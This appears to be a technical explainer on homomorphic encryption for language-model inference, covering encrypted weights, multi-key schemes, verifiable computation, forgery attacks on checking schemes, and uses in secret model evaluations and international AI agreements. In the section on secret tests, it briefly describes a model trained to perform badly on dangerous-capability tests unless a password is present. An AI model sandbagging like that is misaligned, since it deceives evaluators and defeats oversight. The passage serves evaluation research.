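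If the four bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, this is an AND gate, and if they are 0, 1, 1, 0, it is XOR. The server does the same arithmetic in both cases, and its operator can't tell which gate it has run. Multiplying every possible input to a gate by an encrypted 0 or 1 and adding the results hides the wiring in a similar way. Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 that a universal circuit, which can run any program of n gates, needs only n log n gates, up to a constant factor. The operator also can't see when a program has finished, so every run has to take as long as the longest one allowed.

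Hiding the computation itself is seldom very useful for language models, because most of them follow the well-known transformer design and their value lies in the weights. A developer who wants to hide the number of layers could add dummy layers with encrypted weights of zero. In a typical transformer, these would not change the model's output, because each layer adds its output to its input.

### Why encrypted weights cost more

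In the toy scheme with two secret numbers, multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight takes three multiplications, while multiplying two ciphertexts takes nine and requires the server to relinearise the result. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplication and the key switching and rescaling that go with it often account for most of the work in an encrypted computation.

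The difference is easiest to see with whole matrices. If we stack many ciphertexts, their random parts form a matrix A and their b values form a matrix B, with

B − SA ≈ M

Here M holds the client's data and S is a matrix made from the secret key. To apply a readable weight matrix U, the server multiplies both sides by it:

BU − S(AU) ≈ MU

BU and AU together encrypt MU, and both are ordinary matrix products that the server can compute with the same fast software scientists use for unencrypted data. If the weights are encrypted as well, U is available only as B′ − A′S′, and multiplying out gives four matrix products, BB′, BA′, AB′ and AA′. The server must first rearrange one of the encrypted matrices so that the secret key is at the outer edge of every term rather than between the matrices being multiplied.

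Park (2025), in *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication*, timed the multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on one processor thread. It took 1.47 seconds with neither matrix encrypted, 17.1 seconds with one encrypted and 85.2 seconds with both encrypted. Of those 85.2 seconds, 57.1 were spent on the four products and 25.5 on rearranging. Encrypting the weights as well as the data therefore made this step five times slower, though Park estimates that an older method would have needed more than 19 hours. The penalty may be larger when generating text one token at a time. The server then multiplies a matrix by a single vector, and Bae and colleagues' general method needs eight ordinary products when both are encrypted, compared with one or two when the weights are unencrypted.

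Attention multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts even when the weights are unencrypted, so encrypting them does not change that part of the model, but it does increase memory use. At the 64-bit modulus in Park's experiment, each encrypted number takes 16 bytes, so eight billion weights would fill 128 GB, compared with 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format.

### Circuit privacy

A client who never sees the weights may still learn something about them from the ciphertext the server returns. Ordinary FHE does not have circuit privacy, which requires that this ciphertext reveal nothing about the server's computation except its result. Costache, Nürnberger and Silde (2023) trace the definition to Gentry's doctoral thesis.

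Suppose the server has two secret weights, 1 and 2, and the client wants to know which comes first. The client uses the toy scheme with a scaling factor of 16 to encrypt the number 1 twice, with errors of 1 and 2. The server multiplies each ciphertext by one weight and adds the results. The decrypted answer is 3 in either order. But before rounding, the client sees 48 + 1×1 + 2×2 = 53 if the weights are 1 and 2, and 48 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 52 if they are 2 and 1. The random part of the ciphertext also reveals the order, although the server can mask that part by adding a fresh encryption of zero.

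The usual remedy for the errors is noise flooding, in which the server adds a large random error before returning the result. The error's range must be wide enough that totals revealing the original value almost never occur. With an error between −2 and 2, for example, a total of 55 could only have come from 53. For CKKS, Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, prove that the noise must grow by about half as many bits as the security level, which is at least about 64 bits for the common 128-bit level. They also give an attack that works if the noise is appreciably smaller. CKKS cannot round this noise away, so it needs a correspondingly larger scaling factor to keep the answer accurate.

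Some exact schemes can avoid flooding. *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost for Free* achieves circuit privacy for shallow circuits by adding a little randomness during the computation, and Costache and colleagues show that BGV does not need flooding if the client is honest. A dishonest client is harder to stop. With a large enough modulus, it could encrypt its two numbers with errors of 1 and 1,000 and read the weights from the digits of the returned error. Döttling and Dujmovic work on protection against dishonest clients in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles*, and Costache and colleagues extend their own construction to provide it.

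With perfect circuit privacy, the client still sees the model's answers, and a client who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* leaves this kind of attack to separate defences.

### Three parties who distrust each other

Suppose a hospital wants to screen photographs of patients' skin for cancer. One company owns the model, another owns the data centre, and none of the three trusts the others. Who should be able to decrypt the result?

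If the hospital holds the only key, the model company has to encrypt its weights under that key. The hospital could then decrypt the whole model if it obtained a copy from the data centre. If the model company holds the key, it could decrypt the photographs in the same way. Everyone would have to trust an outside key holder. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) considers the same three parties and proposes combining homomorphic encryption with a hardware enclave. The purely cryptographic solution is to require two keys.

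In multi-key encryption, each party makes its own key, and the server combines ciphertexts encrypted under different keys. Let the hospital's secret key be 3 and the model company's be 5, with q = 64 and Δ = 16 as before.

- The hospital encrypts 1 with random number 10 and error 1, so b = 30 + 16 + 1 = 47.
- The company encrypts 2 with random number 9 and error 2. This gives 45 + 32 + 2 = 79, so b = 15.
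- The data centre adds the b values to get 62 and keeps both random numbers.

Decryption now takes both secrets: 62 − 10×3 − 9×5 = −13, which is 51 modulo 64 and rounds to 3. Neither party needs to reveal its secret. The company computes 9 × 5 = 45, adds a small random error and sends the hospital the result, say 46, which is called a partial decryption. The company has to add the error because anyone who knew the exact 45 could work out its secret. The hospital subtracts 46 and its own 30 from 62, gets −14, or 50 modulo 64, and again rounds to 3. Since the hospital keeps the 30 private, only it can read the answer.

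Multiplication is more complicated, because the result contains the two parties' secrets multiplied together, and neither party alone can publish an encryption of that product. In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, Chen, Dai and colleagues built the missing key from material that each party publishes separately. With one of their parameter sets, a CKKS multiplication took 59 milliseconds for one party, 165 for two and 1,845 for eight. They also ran a small network for recognising handwritten digits in about 1.8 seconds on a laptop, with the image and the model encrypted under different keys.

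Threshold encryption suits a group that agrees on its members beforehand. The members create one public key together, and each keeps a share of the secret key. For example, a group of five hospitals can set up the keys so that any three of them can decrypt a result. With multi-key encryption, a server can combine data from parties who have never been in contact.

Both methods require a large enough error in the partial decryptions. Chen and colleagues specify only that it should be larger than the scheme's ordinary errors, and say that the 32 bits of precision in their experiment left enough room for flooding. Kluczniak and Santato calculate that a multi-key version of CKKS needs about 81 extra bits of noise for two parties and a single query, and 90 for 32 parties and 1,024 queries. By that measure, 32 bits would not have been enough. They also conclude that, contrary to a common belief,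 encrypting the model under its owner's key does not provide circuit privacy by itself. The flooding noise provides it, and about as much is needed as when the server can read the model.

Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* describes a more basic weakness. A dishonest data centre can return the encrypted weights in place of the result. The model company sees only a ciphertext it can't read, so it supplies its partial decryption as usual, and the hospital decrypts the weights. Chen and colleagues had argued that a server working with one party could not learn the other's input, but they assumed the server followed the protocol. The company could check each result before releasing it, but then it would learn the patient's diagnosis.

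In Sperling and Kulkarni's solution, the company hides test inputs among the hospital's data, in slots that the server can't identify. The hospital first decrypts a scrambled version of the result and sends the company a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the test answers. The company releases the real result only if the test answers are correct. For a model with 32,000 parameters, Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance of a successful attack at about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A proof that the data centre ran the agreed computation could serve the same purpose.

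Only the hospital should therefore be able to read the result, and only with the model company's consent. The company then has to take part in every answer, and it needs evidence of what it is consenting to. If the company is willing to show the data centre its weights, or runs the data centre itself, the hospital can go back to holding the only key.

### What stays visible

In every arrangement, the operator still sees each request's time, network address and size. Requests under the same key are also easy to link, because the server has to load the matching evaluation keys, which take up about 45 GB per client in Bel-0.

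The length of an answer can leak too. Belfort says a request adds about 0.5 MB of traffic, and streaming a 100-token answer raises this to 1.4 MB. That is roughly 9 KB per token, so anyone watching the connection can estimate how much the model wrote. The server could hide the length by padding every answer to the maximum, but after a full 128-token prompt, Bel-0 has room for 385 more tokens, which would take almost four minutes at 1.7 tokens per second.

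The client's software can read everything the client sends and receives, since it handles the prompt before encryption and holds the secret key. If the operator supplies that software, for instance as a web page it can change at any time, the client still has to trust the operator.

### Where other techniques place the trust

An FHE client trusts its own device and the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption. Running the model on that device would remove the need for an operator, but Lim and colleagues point out that many developers do not release their weights and many users lack the hardware.

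In an **enclave**, the processor works on readable data and weights, so the client has to trust the chip's maker and a signed statement from the chip about which software it is running. The model runs at nearly full speed. *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models* (Trivedi, 2026) cites measurements on NVIDIA processors in which throughput fell by less than 9% on average, although the wait for the first token grew by up to 26%. However, a successful attack on the hardware exposes everything inside the enclave.

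In **multiparty computation**, several computers each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless by itself. To share the number 5, a client could give 12 to one server and −7 to another. To add shared numbers, each server adds its own pieces, and the client combines the totals. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, so the network often limits the speed. Trivedi cites a system that needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters. The client has to trust the servers not to pool their pieces, unless it acts as one of the computers, but then it must stay online and do a good deal of the work.

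**Functional encryption.** A server with a functional key can read the result of the one function that the key covers, whereas an FHE server gets only an encrypted result. A mail server could learn whether a message is spam and nothing else about it. Users have to trust whoever issues the keys, and too many keys can undo the protection. Suppose a server is allowed to learn 2x + y and 3x + 4y for a hidden pair (x, y), and the results are 16 and 39. It can solve the two equations and get (5, 6). Trivedi shows that a server holding the keys for a complete square weight matrix can recover the hidden input in the same way, unless the matrix loses information. The most efficient schemes can also compute only weighted sums with fixed weights, so they can't handle attention, which multiplies hidden numbers by each other.

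**Program obfuscation.** Obfuscation hides how a program works but leaves its inputs and outputs readable, so by itself it doesn't hide a client's prompt from whoever runs the program. Anyone with an obfuscated model could run it without a key, as often as they liked, and ideally would learn no more about the weights than its answers reveal. The usual formal guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that give the same output for every input. Obfuscation also relies on more assumptions than FHE.

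## Proving that the encrypted computation was the right one

FHE hides the client's data, but it does not force the operator to run any particular calculation. As in the RSA example, a server can change a hidden number without knowing what it is. In the toy FHE scheme, adding 16 to b raises the message by one. Cryptographers call such ciphertexts malleable, and every FHE scheme needs this property.

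A server can also ignore the client's ciphertext, encrypt any answer with the client's public key, and send that back. An operator selling access to an eight-billion-parameter model could instead run a one-billion-parameter model, which takes roughly an eighth of the arithmetic, and return a valid encryption of its answer. The client would decrypt a fluent reply and have no way to tell which model produced it.

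Most research on encrypted models assumes away this possibility by treating the server as honest but curious. *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads encrypted inference over several GPUs, explicitly excludes servers that return incorrect results from its threat model, and Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation either. In *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi write that the assumption may be reasonable when trusted institutions cooperate on their own data, but that an intruder can take over an honest company's server. Intruders did this to at least three inference providers in 2026.

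### What a client's reactions give away

A dishonest server can also use malformed answers to attack the client's key. Suppose the server returns a made-up ciphertext with a = (1, 0) and b = 10. The client subtracts its first secret number, 3, gets 7 and rounds to 0. If b is 11 instead, the client gets 8 and rounds to 1. Suppose also that 0 looks like a normal answer, but 1 makes the client resend its request. The server can then raise b step by step until the client resends at b = 11, and work out that the secret number is 11 − 8 = 3 without seeing a decrypted message.

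A careful client would notice such a simple ciphertext, but the server can disguise it by adding an encryption of zero. The server can also exploit the evaluation keys, because they encrypt values derived from the secret key and look like any other ciphertext. Viand and colleagues cite practical key-recovery attacks on all major FHE schemes, and consider it essentially impossible to keep servers from learning when decryption fails. For example, someone who gets gibberish from a chatbot will usually ask again, and the operator sees the second request.

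So a client that wants secrecy from a dishonest operator also needs a way to check results, preferably before decrypting them.

### What a verifiable scheme has to guarantee

Verifiable FHE adds a fifth operation, Verify, to the usual four. In Viand and colleagues' definition, encryption produces a ciphertext c_x and a tag τ_x, and evaluation produces a result c_y and another tag τ_y, which may be a proof. Verify takes c_y and the two tags and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The scheme must decrypt honestly computed results correctly and meet three other conditions.

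- Completeness: if the server computes f honestly, Verify always returns 1.
- Soundness: no efficient server can make Verify return 1 for a result with Dec(c_y) ≠ f(x), except with negligible probability.
- Privacy: a server that chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them can't tell which it received noticeably better than by guessing.

The soundness condition must hold even if the server has already submitted any number of ciphertexts and learned, for each one, whether the client accepted it and, if so, what it decrypted to. Real servers rarely learn that much, but a definition that assumes they do covers any reaction a client might have. In earlier definitions, the server learned only whether the client had accepted each ciphertext.

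A server can defeat a check that relies on a secret just by learning whether the client accepts each result. Suppose a client hides a test value in one of four slots and always uses the same slot. If the server corrupts slot 1 and the client still accepts, the test value must be in another slot. After at most three such attempts, the server knows where the test value is and can falsify the other slots undetected. If anyone can run the check without a secret, the server learns nothing from the client's verdict, because it could have run the check itself.

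The privacy condition gives the server the same help, but only until it receives the ciphertext it has to identify. If the help continued, the server could break any FHE scheme by applying a function that changes nothing to that ciphertext, giving a valid proof that it had done so, and asking for the decryption.

### Authenticators that travel with the data

An authenticator is a tag that only the holder of a secret can produce. Banks use ordinary authenticators to detect altered messages. For FHE, the tag must also be homomorphic, so that the server can turn valid tags on the inputs into a valid tag on the result. Checking that tag establishes that the server applied the agreed function to the client's own inputs. Only the client can do this check, because it requires the tag's secret.

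One such scheme, called VERITAS, attaches a second value to each message using a polynomial. Let all arithmetic be modulo 11. The client wants to square the message 2, and chooses a secret position 3 and a test value 5. The line 2 + Y has the value 2 at position 0 and 5 at position 3. The client encrypts the line's two coefficients, and the server squares the whole line under encryption:

(2 + Y)² = 4 + 4Y + Y²

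The client decrypts the coefficients and substitutes Y = 3, which gives 25. That is 5², so the test succeeds and the client accepts 4, the value at position 0. A server that replaced the 4 with a 7 would fail the test, because the value at position 3 would be 28 instead of 25.

Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, found a way around this. Modulo 11, every number except 0 gives 1 when raised to the tenth power. If F is the honest result, the server can return

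7 + (F − 7) × Y¹⁰

At position 3, or any other secret position, Y¹⁰ is 1 and the expression equals F, so the test succeeds. At position 0, the expression equals 7. The forgery always works, and the server does not need to know the secret position. The calculation is long, but it is possible because VERITAS includes a procedure in which the client helps keep the polynomials short.

Viand and colleagues describe two other authenticators. With an early one, checking the result takes as much work as repeating the computation, and the second does not allow the result of one multiplication to be used in another. A more basic obstacle for a hosted language model is that only the client can tag new values, so the operator would have to give the client the model's weights.

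### Repetition and hidden tests

In a simpler variant of VERITAS, the client fills half the slots with test values whose results it already knows and the other half with copies of its message m, for example (v₁, m, m, v₂). It accepts the output if the test results are right and the copies all give the same result. This should catch a cheating server that can't tell the test slots from the message slots.

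However, the server can tell the tests from the copies under encryption. In Cheon and Jang's attack, it compares slots homomorphically and computes an encrypted mask, (0, 1, 1, 0), which marks the repeated value. It then runs both the agreed function f and a function g of its own choosing, multiplies the results of f by (1, 0, 0, 1) and those of g by (0, 1, 1, 0), and adds the products. The tests then contain the correct values, f(v₁) and f(v₂), and both copies contain g(m), though the server never learns which slots it has changed.

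They also attacked a scheme that spreads its tests over many ciphertexts. The client sends 11 shuffled copies of each of 105 inputs, together with ten test values, and the server can bootstrap only once, which rules out comparisons. The attack instead falsifies every ciphertext whose hidden value falls into an arbitrary group containing about one value in 32. It succeeds if the group contains at least one of the 105 inputs and none of the ten test values, which happens about 70% of the time. The designers had aimed for about one in 2⁸⁰. More tests would help but add overhead, and for the slot-based version the chance of a successful forgery stays well above negligible whatever the parameters. The hidden test slots that Sperling and Kulkarni use against a dishonest data centre look similar, so their very low estimate of an attacker's chances is worth rechecking.

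### Proofs about operations on ciphertexts

With a succinct proof, or SNARK, the server proves that it obtained the returned ciphertext by applying the agreed sequence of additions, multiplications, key switches and refreshes to the client's ciphertext. The proof does not depend on hiding anything from the server. Since the ciphertexts and evaluation keys are not secret, anyone who has them can in principle check the proof, including an auditor without the decryption key. The client can check it before decrypting and so avoid decrypting a malformed result. The method also works with CKKS, because the server's operations on the ciphertexts are exact even though the messages are approximate.

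Such proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Suppose the server claims that

(1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X²

The client can substitute a random number for X, say 10. The left side gives 21 × 13 = 273, and so does the right. If the server had claimed 8X instead of 7X, the right side would give 283. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so if the client picks from 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, a false claim will almost certainly fail the check. A SNARK turns a whole computation into polynomial equations like this. The prover first commits to all the intermediate values, so that it can't adjust them later, and then answers questions about random points.

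This should suit FHE, whose ciphertexts are already polynomials, but most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo one large prime, often of 254 bits. FHE uses moduli chosen for other reasons and changes them as the calculation proceeds, so the prover has to imitate the FHE modulus. To show that 248 leaves remainder 17 on division by 33, as in the RSA example, it supplies the equation 248 = 7 × 33 + 17 and also proves that 17 is smaller than 33. The comparison takes much more work to prove than the equation, because proof systems handle only addition and multiplication well. The prover typically has to break the number into bits and prove that each is 0 or 1. Viand and colleagues reduce this work by taking the remainder only when a product is about to exceed the proof system's own modulus. With 60-bit numbers and a 254-bit prime, they need only a quarter as many remainders.

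Rounding causes the same trouble because it is not a combination of additions and multiplications either. It occurs in rescaling and several other steps that manage noise. In key switching, the server splits large coefficients into small digits, as it split 40 into 32 + 8 in the toy example, and has to prove that every digit is small. The proof also has to treat each coefficient as a separate value, and a single ciphertext with N = 8,192 contains 16,384 of them.

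The way servers multiply polynomials also makes the proof harder. Multiplying two polynomials with N coefficients term by term takes about N² steps, so servers convert each polynomial into its values at N points, multiply those, and convert back. The conversion, called the number-theoretic transform (NTT), takes only about N log N steps. But the server needs the coefficients for splitting into digits and the values for multiplying, so it has to prove that the two lists describe the same polynomial. *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) does this by computing the polynomial at one random point from both lists, which avoids proving every step of every conversion. If the lists describe different polynomials, the two results will almost certainly differ.

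### How long the proofs take

In 2024, Louis Tremblay Thibault and Michael Walter at the FHE software company Zama produced the first practical proof of a complete bootstrap. They chose TFHE because its bootstrapping is comparatively light. According to Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs*, a direct attempt ran out of memory on a cloud machine with 128 GB, even with toy parameters. But a TFHE bootstrap is a loop of 600 to 700 nearly identical rounds, so they built a prover that handles one round at a time. Each round's proof also shows that the previous round's proof was checked, so the client only has to check the last one. This reduced memory use enough for the prover to run on an ordinary laptop. Systems for proving arbitrary programs were at least a hundred times slower.

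*Proving Correct Execution of TFHE's Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) reports that proving one bootstrap took just under 20 minutes on an Amazon Hpc7a server. Yeoh and colleagues measured 71 milliseconds on a processor for one logic gate, including its bootstrap, so the proof took roughly 17,000 times as long as the computation.

Provers have become much faster since then. HasteBoots (2025) replaced the step-by-step proof of the NTT with a check at random points. It has two versions, one with fast proving and one with smaller proofs. Yeoh and colleagues reran the fast version on an M5 MacBook Pro to compare it with Northstar, and used the developers' figures for the other.

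| Proof of one TFHE bootstrap | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremblay Thibault and Walter (2024) | under 20 minutes | under 10 ms | about 0.2 MB |
| HasteBoots, fast version | 3.25 s | 227 ms | 162.5 MB |
| HasteBoots, smaller proofs | 106 s | 4.6 ms | 4.9 MB |
| Northstar (2026) | 7.31 s | 32 ms | 0.84 MB |

Northstar is the only one of the newer systems whose proofs are both quick to make and small enough to send routinely, though it is not the fastest. Its proof still takes about a hundred times as long as the gate. At that speed, proving a program with a million bootstraps one by one would take 85 days. The gap may also widen again, because FHE keeps getting faster. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* reports achieving this on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU.

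In *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026) built a prover that works directly with FHE's polynomials and merges the claims from successive rounds instead of proving each one. Its proofs are smaller than earlier ones but take much longer to produce and check.

These are all proofs of TFHE bootstraps, while encrypted language models mostly use CKKS. Yeoh and colleagues mention a 2025 system that proves CKKS computations, but it does not support bootstrapping, which a model with many layers needs. Zama lists how to extend proofs from a single bootstrap to a whole program as an open question. *vFHE* (Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues, 2024) provides software that automatically adds proofs to existing FHE programs. This makes experiments easier but does not remove the computation the proofs require.

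Matrix multiplication, the most encouraging case for language models, is easy to check because it is linear. Earlier, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) turned the vector (5, 6) into (16, 39). The client can check this by combining the two rows with random weights, say 7 and 2, to get (20, 15), then multiplying by the vector to get 190. Combining the claimed results with the same weights gives 7 × 16 + 2 × 39, which is also 190. A wrong result would almost certainly fail this check. Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026), in *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, call existing general approaches largely impractical and describe a proof just for multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector, which they consider ready for use. That operation makes up most of a language model's arithmetic. Softmax, the multiplication of ciphertexts in attention, and bootstrapping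 would still need their own proofs.

### Proofs computed under encryption

The server can avoid proving the awkward ciphertext arithmetic, such as rounding and key switching, by proving only that the hidden answer y equals f(x). It can't read x or y, so it has to run the prover under FHE and return an encrypted proof, which only the holder of the secret key can decrypt and check.

*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof system that works backwards through a computation layer by layer. It reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the inputs, which the client knows. The server does not have to commit to the intermediate values, which would take a great deal of computation under encryption. In measurements added in October 2026, on computations with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) additions and multiplications, the server took 21 to 33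 times as long as it would without a proof, and the proofs were 52 to 54 MB. A variant with larger proofs took 10 to 14 times as long. The client did far less work than if it had run the computation itself.

A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, so these tests reached the right order of magnitude. But Laminate uses the exact schemes BGV and BFV, not CKKS, and nobody has used it to run a language model. The system is also new, and in May 2026 its designers corrected an error in how it packed proofs after finding an attack that could have made clients accept false proofs.

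The main weakness of encrypting the proof along with the answer is that checking them can leak information about the key. The client has to decrypt both before it can check anything. A dishonest server can send a ciphertext that decrypts properly for some keys but not for others, and whether the client accepts the answer then reveals something about the key. Yeoh and colleagues object that this approach leaks at least one bit of hidden information. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues find that it is faster than proving the ciphertext operations but offers no stronger privacy than plain FHE. It therefore suits a client that is mainly worried about wrong answers and can hide whether it accepted them.

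### Attestation by an enclave

An operator could also run the FHE program inside an enclave. The chip then signs a statement covering both the program and the ciphertext it produced, which anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check. This requires no mathematical proof, so rounding and key switching are no harder to cover than other operations. Because the enclave handles only ciphertexts, someone who broke into it could falsify results but not simply read the prompt. However, the falsified results might again expose the key through the client's reactions.

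The large ciphertexts and evaluation keys strain the limited memory of some enclaves. A greater concern is whether the signatures can be trusted. In 2023, Viand and colleagues thought that enclaves' integrity guarantees, unlike their secrecy guarantees, had mostly resisted practical attacks. Three years later, Yeoh and colleagues cited attacks that compromise both, including one that intercepts the connection between processor and memory. An operator is well placed to attempt this because it has physical access to its machines.

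### Which model ran

*Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (ACM Computing Surveys, 2026) identifies two open problems: verifying that the inputs to an encrypted computation are correct, and verifying that the intended algorithm ran. For a language model, both checks involve the weights, which the operator supplies as an input and often wants to keep secret.

When the weights w are secret, soundness becomes a weaker condition. Instead of requiring that the answer equal f(x), Viand and colleagues require only that it equal f(x, w) for some w. The proof therefore shows that the server ran a model with the agreed architecture, but the operator can choose the weights. The proof would still be valid if the operator retrained the model to favour certain products, or even if it set every weight in the last layer to zero and added a constant of its choice, which would make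 the model give the same answer to every prompt. The operator could also choose extremely large weights to make the noise overflow, causing the failed decryptions from which it can learn about the key.

The remedy is a commitment, a short string that the operator computes from the weights and publishes beforehand. It must be binding, so that nobody can find other weights that produce the same string, and it should hide the weights. A common construction cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one hash is left. Adding random data to each block stops anyone from testing guesses about its contents. For every request, the operator then proves that the answer equals f(x, w), that w matches the published commitment, and that all the weights lie within a permitted range. The proof must be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about w beyond these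 facts.

Checking a hash inside a proof takes a lot of computation, and Deo and Tremblay Thibault list designing hash functions that suit FHE's polynomials as an open problem. In many proof systems the prover already commits to the values it uses, so the operator could commit to the weights once in that form and refer to that commitment in every later proof.

If the weights are public, as with Llama 3.1 8B, anyone can recompute the commitment. If they are secret, the client must trust the operator about what the commitment represents, but it can test the model first. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client send validation questions with known answers and then require every later answer to come from the same committed weights. Without the commitment, the operator could pass the test with a good model and then switch to a worse one. Even with it, the model could have flaws that the test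 did not cover. Outside auditors and parties to a treaty could use the same commitment to refer to a model they have examined.

Many operators add their own instructions before the client's prompt, and they need to commit to these as well as to the weights. They also need to commit to the random number that decides which token the model draws. An operator free to choose this number could run the genuine model repeatedly and return whichever answer it preferred, with a valid proof each time.

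## What verifiable encrypted computation would allow

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, argues that cryptography lets people, businesses and governments deal with each other without unconditional trust (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). If encrypted computation and its proofs were efficient enough for everyday use, people could apply this idea to AI models in four ways, though some would still require a good deal of trust.

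| Use | Secret inputs | Who holds the key | What the proof shows | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a hosted model confidential questions | The client's prompt, and often the operator's weights | The client | The answer came from the committed weights | The answer, to the client |
| Testing a secret model with a secret test | The developer's weights and the evaluator's questions | The evaluator, if the developer runs the test; otherwise both jointly | The score came from the committed weights and the evaluator's test | A score, to the evaluator or both |
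| Running weights in an untrusted data centre | The weights and the prompts | The owner of the weights | The data centre ran the owner's program on the owner's ciphertexts | The answers, to the owner |
| Checking an agreement between rival states | One state's code, data and weights, and the other's tests | Both states jointly | The verdict came from the agreed program and the committed records | Yes or no, to both |

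A state can commit to its records in the same way as an operator commits to its weights.

### Confidential questions to a hosted model

A company planning a takeover could encrypt its documents and ask a hosted model to look for problems. An intruder or a court could get only ciphertext from the operator.

Summarising and drafting suit this arrangement, but many assistants also search the web or run other programs. An operator can't pass on a search query that it can't read. The company's own device could decrypt the query, run the search and send back encrypted results, but then the search engine would see the query. If the operator holds the documents to be searched, it can compare them with an encrypted query. In the simplest method, the operator must process every document for each query, because skipping one would reveal that it was irrelevant. The dissertation *Private, Verifiable,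 and Auditable AI Systems* (2025) instead uses multiparty computation and enclaves for confidential language models and document retrieval.

### A secret test for a secret model

Developers want to keep their weights secret, and evaluators have reason to keep their questions secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that if a test is public, a developer can train its model to pass it. They make this point in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report on how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI.

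With verifiable FHE, the evaluator would encrypt its questions and marking scheme under its own key. The developer would run the model and the marking program on the ciphertexts, then return an encrypted score with a proof. The marking has to happen under encryption too, because an evaluator who received all the answers could use them to train an imitation of the model. A score out of 1,000 reveals at most about 10 bits of information, and a pass-or-fail result reveals at most one.

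A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities can be computed correctly and still be misleading. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it would score low on the test, and the proof of that score would be valid. Finding the password might require inspecting the training code and data, which would have to be added as secret inputs. An evaluator who receives only a score also can't notice and follow up on strange answers. Proofs for the model's later answers have to refer to the same commitment as the score, to show that the tested model produced them.

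Enclaves already allow a version of this. Ben Harack wrote in Lawfare in April 2026 that an approach piloted by the privacy software developer OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic could be applied at scale. Interest in the problem is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about models without unrestricted access to the weights.

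### Valuable weights in somebody else's data centre

A developer may need to rent computers from a company or in a country it doesn't trust. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. If the weights are encrypted, a thief who copies them gets nothing usable. The data centre could run the model on its own prompts, because anyone can encrypt with the public key, but it couldn't read the answers. The developer would have to protect one secret key instead of every machine that handles the weights.

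Encrypting the weights slows the computation, and the developer has to decrypt every answer, so a developer that sells access to the model can read its customers' conversations. To keep the conversations private too, the developer and each customer would need a joint key, as in the hospital example.

### An agreement between rival states

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but neither will show its code, data or weights to a rival. Ordinary inspections often reveal more than whether a state has complied, and fear of this has blocked agreements in the past. According to Harack and colleagues, this fear is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system.

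An encrypted check could in principle release only a yes or a no. The argument that this would be enough has four premises:

1. The states can write the rule as a program.
2. The records that go into the program describe what really happened.
3. The records cover every relevant computer.
4. The verdict reveals little beyond whether the state complied.

Verifiable FHE guarantees that the program ran correctly on the records and that nobody saw them. The premises need separate support.

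Some rules are easy to write as a program. The program can enforce a limit on training by adding up the operations in each job, and a ban on certain data by comparing files with a list. Harack and colleagues' scheme also requires rules that a computer can apply to digital records, although the program could be as complex as an AI system that reads text or watches video. A rule that permits hacking for defence but not for attack is much harder to apply, because the same request can serve either purpose. A state could also split a forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs, so the program has to look for connections between jobs. Models that use the internet are also harder to check, because they exchange data with machines that the check doesn't cover.

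Where a program can't decide, Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine the records in a closed facility and report one bit per judgement. The states can wipe a computer's memory afterwards, but the assessors would remember what they had seen. In the most extreme version, assessors would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think is unworkable in most cases.

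A commitment stops a state from changing its records later, but the records may be false from the start. A state could train a forbidden model, commit to the records of a smaller run, and supply a valid proof that the smaller run was within the limit. Cryptography alone can't prevent this, so the records must come from equipment that both states trust and that is attached to the computers doing the work.

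With trustworthy records, the states wouldn't need to check every job. If 1% of a state's jobs break the rule, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Sampling is much less likely to find a single forbidden job among thousands, so the program should examine every large job.

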